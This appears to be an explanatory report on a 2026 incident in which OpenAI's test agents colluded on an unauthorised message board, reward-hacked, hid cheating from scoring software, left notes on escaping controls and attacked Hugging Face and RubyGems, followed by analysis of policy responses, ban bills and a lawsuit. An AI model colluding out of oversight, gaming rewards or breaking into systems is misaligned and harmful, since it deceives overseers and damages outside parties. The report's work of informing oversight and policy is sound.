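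Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the analysis and limited it to 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using such message boards since May, and they kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The agreement also excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

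The investigators had only six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they don't believe this agent deceived them but can't confirm it. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not a reliable way to judge whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

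OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed its most advanced training runs, and promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring of its agents. It called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI had said in its safety policy that it would halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it had adequate safeguards. Newton of Platformer asked in July whether this model qualified and got no answer.

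Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports that Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its agents hacked other companies, and that Meta disclosed one. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also hit a German wiki and RubyGems, a library of shared code. Outside researchers say the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI insists the agents' actions were "benign". Security researchers allege attacks on more than two dozen other sites, which OpenAI had not confirmed when Futrelle wrote in mid-September.

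### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports his best-known claim, that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

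Researchers had been saying such things for years, and Coxon was fairly junior, but his post drew more than 125 million views, partly because of his employer. As NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* explains, former OpenAI employees started Anthropic to build AI more safely, so a resignation there over safety seemed more alarming than one elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

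Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had also given up money by leaving before his shares in the company vested. He told her that he had been there for four months and needed six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

Coxon's early departure is good evidence that he was sincere. Someone hoping to profit from hype would probably have waited two more months, although he still holds OpenAI shares, which a cynic could see as a financial motive. His forecast could still be wrong, and much of what he offered was testimony about his colleagues' beliefs. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried that pressure to race would make companies skip steps later.

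Coxon and Hubinger agree that current models can't cause extinction. They fear a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which is the kind of pause the 2023 letter called for.

### Three ways to dismiss the attack

Newton published his column on "AI denialism" in late July, a month before the investigators reported. He had posted on Bluesky about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. Replies from other users troubled him, but there are stronger versions of their arguments than the ones they gave.

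Some said that the attack was a marketing stunt. Newton considers a stronger version of this claim, that OpenAI could use a real security failure to advertise how powerful its models are. It could also use the failure to lobby. In its account, OpenAI warns that other models, including open-source ones, will soon be just as capable, and Platformer notes that the company has reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models.

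Newton replies that OpenAI lost control of its models and took days to notice, and that law enforcement became involved. He doubts that any publicity could outweigh the damage of selling a product that might attack other companies.

The later evidence supports him. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A company staging a stunt would be very unlikely to let the victim announce it first and then publish evidence of its own negligence. OpenAI may still benefit from how people interpret the attack,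 which is a reason to read its policy proposals carefully but not to doubt that the attack happened.

Other users told Newton that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about. They were partly right. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Greenblatt and his colleagues found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to hide their cheating from the scoring software. Words like "wanted" and "decided" can also shift blame from the company that ran the agents to the agents themselves, and OpenAI had told the agents to hack something.

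Newton accepts that the companies are responsible for what their models do, but argues that a company can be responsible for a model without fully controlling it. OpenAI's investigation is good evidence for this, because it found the same behavior outside hacking tests. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software but found a way to copy the original instead, and received a high score. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

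Agents also picked up goals from one another. One wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

None of this requires malice or consciousness, and Bostrom's paperclip machine had neither. One user told Newton that an agent's only intent comes from the prompt that starts it. If so, the incident is more worrying, because the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

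A third reply was that the models had merely imitated hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. If that were the whole explanation, we would learn more from the attack about the stories than about capable AI in general, and developers might prevent a repeat by choosing training text more carefully. Newton thinks this is beside the point, because a company whose data is being stolen doesn't care where the models got the idea, and because people should worry more if stories about rogue AI help to produce it.

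OpenAI's findings suggest that training was a more important cause than fiction. Unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their test environment both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, though OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed. It believes the messaging began because it had trained other agents to work in teams and the habit carried over. Science fiction may be why the agents called themselves a "swarm", but it is a poor explanation for behaviour that increased as training went on.

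Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. This matters because the company competes with OpenAI and gains credibility when people take these dangers seriously. The investigations have since confirmed the main facts he relied on. But he wrote the column before Anthropic disclosed its own agents' attacks, so readers can't tell from it whether he would have been as hard on Anthropic.

### The president's "HOAX" and the broadcasters

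On 14 September President Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that AI taking over the world, "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". RedState's sympathetic article *Trump* (2026) reprints the post and another, in which he says the people warning about AI are the same ones who warned about climate change. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) includes further posts in which he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

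Trump offered one argument. Two days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed a slowdown, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He seems to have meant that such a request must be suspicious. But people rarely invent a danger to ruin their own businesses, so if the regulation would bankrupt AI companies, the executives' warnings are more believable. His argument also conflicts with the theory that the warnings are marketing.

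Only part of Trump's statement is denialism in McKee and Diethelm's sense. The claim that AI will take over the world is a forecast, and informed people also reject it. But "all other things bad" includes the break-ins, and the companies responsible had already admitted to several of them.

Trump has his own interests in AI. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* points out that he launched Stargate, a $500 billion AI venture with OpenAI and others, and that his financial disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares. These interests make him no more reliable than the companies, but they don't show that he is wrong.

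Conservative broadcasters quickly took up the comparison with climate change. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, an article from the liberal watchdog Media Matters, collects examples. Ben Shapiro said warnings about AI resembled "climate change apocalyptic talk" about melting ice caps and drowning polar bears. The warnings reminded Laura Ingraham of "COVID hysteria". Jesse Watters predicted that "some people get rich and we all still survive". Yampolskiy had also compared the AI debate to climate change, but to discredit people who dismissed AI risk.

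The broadcasters assume that the earlier warnings were false. The National Memo replies that the planet has warmed as predicted and that Covid vaccines saved lives. RedState makes the milder claim that people who predict doom are generally wrong. That is a sensible reason to be sceptical at first, but it can't replace looking at the evidence for a particular danger. The track record of such predictions is especially unhelpful for judging the risk of extinction. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be here to notice if one had come true, so we would see the same record whether the risk had been small or large.

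Will Cain of Fox gave a better example, nuclear power, which he said "vested interests" had stopped and set back by half a century. He saw the same "playbook of fears" in the warnings about climate change and Covid. As the nuclear example shows, blocking a technology can also do harm, and someone could accept that without denying that AI is dangerous.

Conservatives weren't united behind Trump either. At a debate during the Republican midterm convention, Joe Allen, who used to cover transhumanism for Steve Bannon's podcast, argued against AI. He called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies.

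### The voluntary accord

The administration has put no binding limits on how companies develop AI, but according to Platformer, it made them restrict their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. As a result, Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself in July and turned to Chinese ones.

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order on AI, and he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order mainly tells federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so it covers systems far weaker than anything Yudkowsky or Bostrom would call superintelligent. The order puts no duties on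 companies and has no penalties, but it asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, which could change the reach of existing laws if Congress adopted it.

The accord has more substance. As iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes it, the companies promised to

- set up internal controls that track what their models can do,
- create internal teams to run those controls,
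- work with independent outside auditors, and
- form an independent committee to oversee the teams.

Trump called these promises morally binding, but they aren't legally binding. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Still, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Arnold & Porter adds that voluntary promises can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. That could matter if someone sued a company over a rogue agent.

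On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI so that America keeps its lead. The force will consult consumers, religious organisations and the AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* reports that Clayton must also prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats".

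CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and should have announced how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its independent committee should have met to review whether the company is keeping its promises. The controls are partly meant to prevent models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face.

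The government could call the danger a hoax and still sign the accord, probably in part because Trump's posts and the accord concern different dangers. The posts are mostly about AI destroying humanity, while the accord is mostly about keeping models under control and checking that companies do so. A person can dismiss the risk of extinction and still not want OpenAI's agents breaking into other people's servers.

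The accord also fits Trump's view that the president should be in charge. He wrote on 14 September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. On that view, Congress doesn't need to pass new AI laws because the president can deal directly with the people who run the industry.

The companies can also keep building, nobody pays a fine for breaking a promise, and the administration can tell worried voters that it has acted. It had reason to reassure them before the midterm elections. In an August poll cited by The New Republic, 75% of the public opposed data centres in their communities. These motives are inferred from the circumstances, and the administration hasn't described its reasons this way.

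They don't completely remove the contradiction. The companies agreed to monitor the "alignment" of their models, which makes sense only if a model might act against its makers' intentions. The administration is therefore taking precautions against a small version of the danger that the president says doesn't exist.

### Ball, Dow and Futrelle on what the incidents mean

The science writer Philip Ball made a more careful sceptical case in Prospect after Coxon's resignation. He thinks AI poses real risks, including the theft of creative work, job losses, data centres' energy use and the power of AI companies. He also accepts that malicious people could use AI to disrupt the internet or even to help make biological weapons, though he thinks the weapons could be hard to make. He objects that journalists covering the extinction warnings assumed the people who build AI must know best, and barely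 questioned where the claims came from.

Ball argues that the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that predictions of doom strengthen the myth as much as promises of abundance do. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that rules based on a "future fantasy" would distract governments from regulating existing technology.

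Ball is right that knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone good at predicting the next decade, and Coxon's and Hubinger's views deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's. But some of his other arguments aren't relevant to the danger. He points out that few cognitive scientists share Geoffrey Hinton's suspicion that AI is already conscious, and that companies define AGI to suit themselves. Both may be true, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to be conscious or meet anyone's definition of AGI. Stilgoe's warning is also a weaker argument against rules on how companies test their agents, because governments have to deal with those agents now.

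Benjamin Dow, a management professor who studies belief in conspiracy theories, worries about bad reasoning on every side. In The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip* (November 2026), he writes that it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of hiding information or serving themselves, but much less reasonable to believe that they are deliberately destroying jobs to make people dependent on government payments. He says a conspiracy theory becomes a problem when its believers treat contrary evidence as further proof of the plot. He counts Trump's posts as conspiratorial rhetoric because Trump dismissed the debate, without evidence, as a scheme that helps China.

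Dow's test also applies to the marketing theory. It was reasonable to suspect a stunt in July, but anyone who still believes the theory, and takes OpenAI's embarrassing report as proof of how elaborate the stunt was, has stopped responding to evidence.

Futrelle drew the opposite conclusion from Ball. Writing in *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, he compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because a person who sees one in the kitchen can assume there are more behind the wall. This was a reasonable guess, and further break-ins came to light after July. The comparison supports the claim that companies have other security failures much better than it supports the claim that AI will kill everyone.

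Futrelle connects the two by quoting Cotra, who wrote that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra's view carries weight because she helped investigate the attack, but she says in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that these are her personal opinions, and there is no agreed way to measure progress toward a takeover. The remaining steps might also be much harder. To take over, an AI would have to survive outside its maker's computers, gather resources without being caught, and defeat the people trying to stop it. The agents in July got in one another's way and misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs once it noticed them.

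The incidents show that OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing. The agents acted against another company without any person telling them to, and OpenAI didn't notice for about a week. This refutes the claim that AI can only do what its makers intend. The models ordinary customers use have full safeguards, so the incidents don't establish that those models would behave the same way.

The attack doesn't show that extinction is likely either. Suppose, for illustration, that such an attack is twice as likely in a world where AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe as in one where it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, everyone should then double their odds. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Doubling gives 2 to 4, or about 33%. The sceptical group would go from 0.12%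 to about 0.24%. If the attack were ten times as likely in the catastrophic world, the worried group would move to 71% and the sceptical group only to 1.2%.

Two people can take the attack fully into account and still disagree about extinction as much as before, but they can agree more easily about what companies should do next. Futrelle wants aggressive regulation, and Ball notes that many informed critics have been asking for oversight for years. Cotra told Axios that companies and governments need minimum standards so that models stop being motivated to cheat, and that somebody has to enforce the rules "uniformly and fairly". The accord of 29 September provides for standards but has nobody to enforce them.

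## September to December 2026: bills and a lawsuit to stop advanced AI

The White House accord depends on companies keeping their word. In the same month, legislators in Washington and London proposed laws to ban superintelligence. In November, four advocacy groups asked a Californian court to stop the companies under existing laws.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence outright, pause work on the most advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both measures. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban.

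The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so it would stay illegal even if scientists proved it safe, unless Congress changed the law. By contrast, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set conditions for lifting its prohibition, and even MIRI's draft treaty allows for an end. Some supporters of the bill may want less than a permanent ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, who called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

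The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have covered chatbots already on sale, which arguably match an ordinary person at a broad range of written tasks. By 23 September, the definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the announcement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

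Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty. It would be difficult to use in court because a prosecutor would have to prove that a model could do something no model has ever done and nobody could safely test.

The rule for the pause is much clearer. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would apply to systems whose training used 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's 2023 order and ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. The pause would be a moratorium, starting at once and ending when the new department had its full staff and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

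The department could take years to hire its staff. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by approving weak rules. The bill's effect therefore depends heavily on who runs the department, and the current president told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence.

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this means forcing the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. If Google received this penalty over a single AI model, it would have to close a search engine and an email service that billions of people use. A court might hesitate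 to do that, and the penalty won't deter companies much if they don't expect a court to impose it.

The pause would not apply to smaller systems. Casar stressed that the bill wouldn't stop all AI, and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The United States would use export controls to keep other countries from building it.

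Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but it needed votes in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. It had not become law by December 2026. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Sobel's bill and ControlAI's American draft

On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons that would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence. It would also require Britain to promote an international ban. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill.

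According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition doesn't compare machines with people. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could materially help someone build such a system.

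This definition is closer to what people fear, and officials could test parts of it, such as a model's ability to break into government computers. But it measures power over the state, which depends on the state as well as on the AI. A fairly simple hacking program might count as superintelligence if a ministry had very poor security, then stop counting once the ministry improved it.

More than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce without the government, rarely become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date for the second reading, the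 first full debate on a bill's principles, and describes the bill as unlikely to progress much further without the government's support. Britain had not banned superintelligence by December.

ControlAI has also shown members of Congress from both parties a draft for the United States. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, describes it as a ban on superintelligence that would let companies continue other AI development for defence and economic competitiveness. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. This campaigner's description isn't a legal definition, but it shows how much AI he would still allow. Sanders and Casar would stop far more AI development. ControlAI advised them, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda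 felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

### The data-centre moratorium

In March, Sanders had tried to slow AI in a different way, announcing a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would prohibit building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to ensure, among other things, that

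- the federal government approves AI products before companies release them,
- workers share in the gains from AI and policies prevent job losses, and
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or go ahead without the local community's approval.

The bill uses both arguments for abolition. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, but most of its conditions for ending the moratorium concern work, pollution and local control. One Congress can't prevent a later one from repealing its laws, so Congress could end the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, which makes them a bargaining position.

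The bill counts any site as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or racks designed to receive at least 20 kilowatts each. A large supercomputer for weather forecasting could qualify even if it never ran an AI model. A smaller site also qualifies if people use it to develop or run AI "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define.

The Department of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill creates no prison sentences of its own. It relies on export controls to pressure other countries and does not require the government to negotiate a treaty. The Department of Commerce would have to block exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without laws like those Congress was supposed to pass. The export ban would begin the day the bill became law, before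 the United States had such laws itself, so American companies could sell AI chips to almost nobody abroad.

In late April, LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) listed the bill as in the Senate commerce committee with no cosponsors. The bill would have done less to stop advanced AI than the September bill, because a company with enough chips could have kept training more powerful models in the data centres it already had.

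### One model under the different proposals

Suppose a company has a model that can do most AI research, but only its own staff can use it. The company can still switch the model off, and training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This case matters because such a model might help the company build a superintelligence before outsiders knew about it.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Would it ban this model? |
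|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Possibly, because AI research requires programming, mathematics, writing and planning |
| Sanders and Casar, bill of 23 September | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not as a superintelligence, but the pause would stop further work on it |
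| Sobel's bill | AI that can seriously damage British security by defeating human authorities | Not for its research ability alone, but the government might restrict it as a precursor |
| ControlAI's American draft, as Miotti describes it | Autonomous AI that could outcompete humanity and that nobody can control | Not while the company controls it |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building or upgrading AI data centres | No, but the company couldn't build more capacity to run it |

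The two bills to ban superintelligence cover development as well as deployment, so they would apply even to a model kept secret. Under the approval system that Sanders and Casar propose, companies would submit a plan before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A company that never released its model would avoid the final approval, though it would still need a charter.

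The bill of 23 September might also ban the model for having "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to modify its own functions, deceive humans or help design weapons of mass destruction. Casar said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". Roll Call likewise reports a ban on systems with these characteristics. But Stan reports that the bill's summary treats self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. If it is only a warning sign, the company might resume work on its research model once it had a charter. Congress would need to settle this point first, because AI that improves AI is the most plausible route to a superintelligence.

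Sobel's definition has the opposite weakness. A model could become very good at building its successors without threatening the British state, and by the time it did, officials might be unable to enforce the law. The bill's effectiveness therefore depends almost entirely on how the government uses its power over precursors. The law would affect at least one leading developer, because Google DeepMind is based in London, but it couldn't stop a company in California.

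### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable Education Fund sued five AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court. Common Dreams lists the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company. The groups want the court to order the companies to stop developing and releasing new models until there are safeguards.

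They argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance. In California this means something that harms health, or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and that affects a considerable number of people at once. A factory that fills a town with smoke is a typical example. A court can order the owner to stop, even if no law mentions that kind of factory. The theory therefore suits people who think Congress won't act in time.

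As evidence, the groups cite the incidents in which companies lost control of their agents, the resignations of worried employees, and the companies' own warnings that AI could help with bioweapons or kill everyone. The complaint says the developers don't fully understand their models and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the suit, says the companies must "match their rhetoric with action".

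The companies' most obvious defence is that extinction is too speculative to justify an order, but some of their executives have spent years telling the public to take the risk seriously. Those warnings still aren't enough for the plaintiffs to win. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone hasn't admitted that his company's next model will probably do so, and courts are reluctant to forbid something merely because it might do harm later.

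The companies can also argue that these are the wrong plaintiffs. Under California's civil code, a private party can sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury, different in kind from the public's. If AI threatens everyone equally, an advocacy group has no special injury. Cities and counties don't need a special injury to sue on behalf of the public. In 2017 a Californian appeal court upheld a ruling in such a case against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

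The lead-paint case helps the plaintiffs on another point by showing that selling a product can be a public nuisance in California. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to accept this. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021, partly because it thought such policy decisions belonged to legislators. The AI companies will probably make the same argument. They could add that a nuisance must be unreasonable, so the court has to consider the good their products do, and that some of their work is constitutionally protected speech.

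The plaintiffs' best evidence of injury concerns harms that have already happened, which are much easier to prove than a risk of extinction. Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative cites chatbots that pushed children towards suicide and AI tools that turned children's photographs into sexual abuse material. But an order against new models would be a poor remedy for those injuries, because it would leave the existing chatbots on sale. An order on safety features for children would be a better remedy, but it would do nothing about superintelligence.

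Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the companies' formal answers weren't due before mid-December. Even a complete victory would bind only five companies. The suit is perhaps more likely to succeed in a smaller way, by forcing the developers to hand over internal documents about what they knew.

The groups ask for more than Sanders does in one respect, because they would stop new models at the five companies however much computation those models used. In September the Alliance for Secure AI had praised Sanders and Casar but declined to endorse their ban, saying "a more measured approach" was necessary.

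### Slowing down instead of stopping

Many people in the industry want governments to slow AI down without banning anything. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" calls for the United States to lead the creation of an international regulator to slow development. Common Dreams reports wide support for it among industry insiders. Dario Amodei's September essay similarly proposes three steps towards a slower race.

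Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, suggests a law requiring all AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a database that anyone could watch in real time. Academics, auditors and rival companies could then raise the alarm if they saw something dangerous. He compares this to air traffic control, but unlike air traffic controllers, the people watching the database could not give orders. The database might also help competitors copy the most effective methods.

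Miotti objects to pacing because, if superintelligence would kill everyone, reaching it more slowly would "do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He is right that slowing the race does not ensure that it stops. Even if all three of Amodei's steps succeeded, a company could still build a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control.

But "nothing" is too strong, because a delay gives researchers time to make AI safer. Suppose superintelligence is *D* years away at the present speed, safety research needs *S* more years, and governments slow development by a factor of *k*. Pacing gives researchers enough time if

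*k* × *D* ≥ *S*.

If superintelligence is three years away and governments halve the speed of development, researchers have six years. That is enough if they need five years, but not if they need fifteen. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how long the research will really take (*S*). This uncertainty is the best argument for Miotti's side, because a prohibition with conditions stays in place until the research succeeds, whereas pacing works only if the schedule is slow enough. The formula also assumes that safety research continues at full speed. If researchers need more advanced models to study, slowing development raises *S* as well.

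Miotti's own proposal also has a weakness, because ControlAI's American draft would let companies continue developing AI short of superintelligence. They could quickly reach a point only a small, easily hidden step away from it. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, but pacing would slow the approach to it. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would address this better than a ban on superintelligence alone.

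A third reply is that pacing and prohibition need many of the same enforcement tools. Whether governments want to slow training runs or forbid them, they must know who has the chips and how they are being used. An international regulator that had spent three years enforcing limits on the pace of training would be far better able to enforce a ban than a new one. Miotti, however, rejects a global regulator and would rely on a coalition of strong countries.

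The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supported pacing, which is a political advantage. Their support is also a reason for suspicion, since companies that help set the speed may choose one that suits them.

### China, vague definitions and lost benefits

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. MIRI estimates that Chinese developers are about six months behind. If that is right, they would be about eighteen months ahead after a two-year American pause that China didn't join. Trump describes AI as a race with China, and in September he said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

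Miotti answers that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so no country should want to build one first. This argument works only if people couldn't control a superintelligence, which would make being first worthless. If they could control it, a country that stopped alone might be powerless against one that hadn't. Miotti wants to avoid that outcome through agreements between countries, backed by deterrence and the West's control over advanced chips, but says little about what the coalition would do if China refused.

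One compromise would be a law that takes effect only when other major countries adopt a similar one. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would support slowing down or pausing if others did too. A conditional law would test whether they meant it, with little disadvantage to the United States, but each government could wait for the others to go first. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a more limited first step, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

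It is unclear from Chinese officials' statements whether China would accept limits of its own. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who responded to Amodei's essay by criticizing its tone, complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

The objection to vague definitions is stronger. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Sanders and Casar said in their announcement that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI. Their list of precursors includes the ability to deceive humans, which current models have shown in tests. The bill could make existing products illegal if the listed traits are banned, but the objection is much weaker if they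 are only warning signs.

The main definition is also unclear. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, a professional or the best person in the world, and the law's reach would depend greatly on which one a court chose. The court would also have to decide what counts as a domain. Calculators have outperformed everyone at arithmetic for decades, but arithmetic could be treated as a domain or as a small part of mathematics. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a law with a possible 20-year prison sentence would face a serious challenge.

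Developers would also have trouble obeying it, because they can't fully predict a model's abilities before training. The compute threshold avoids this problem, but the Sanders-Casar bill uses it for the temporary pause and relies on the vague definition for the permanent ban. The sponsors could improve the bill by letting the department publish tests that a model must fail to be legal. Companies might then train models to do badly on those tests, so inspectors would need to keep some tests secret.

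Under the bill, a pause of a year or two would delay some medical research but leave existing tools in place. A permanent ban might sacrifice far more, because if superintelligence could ever be made safe, people would lose its benefits indefinitely. The sponsors could reduce this loss without making the next few years any more dangerous by adding the 2025 Statement's conditions for ending the ban: scientific consensus on safety and public support.

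### Candidates and public opinion

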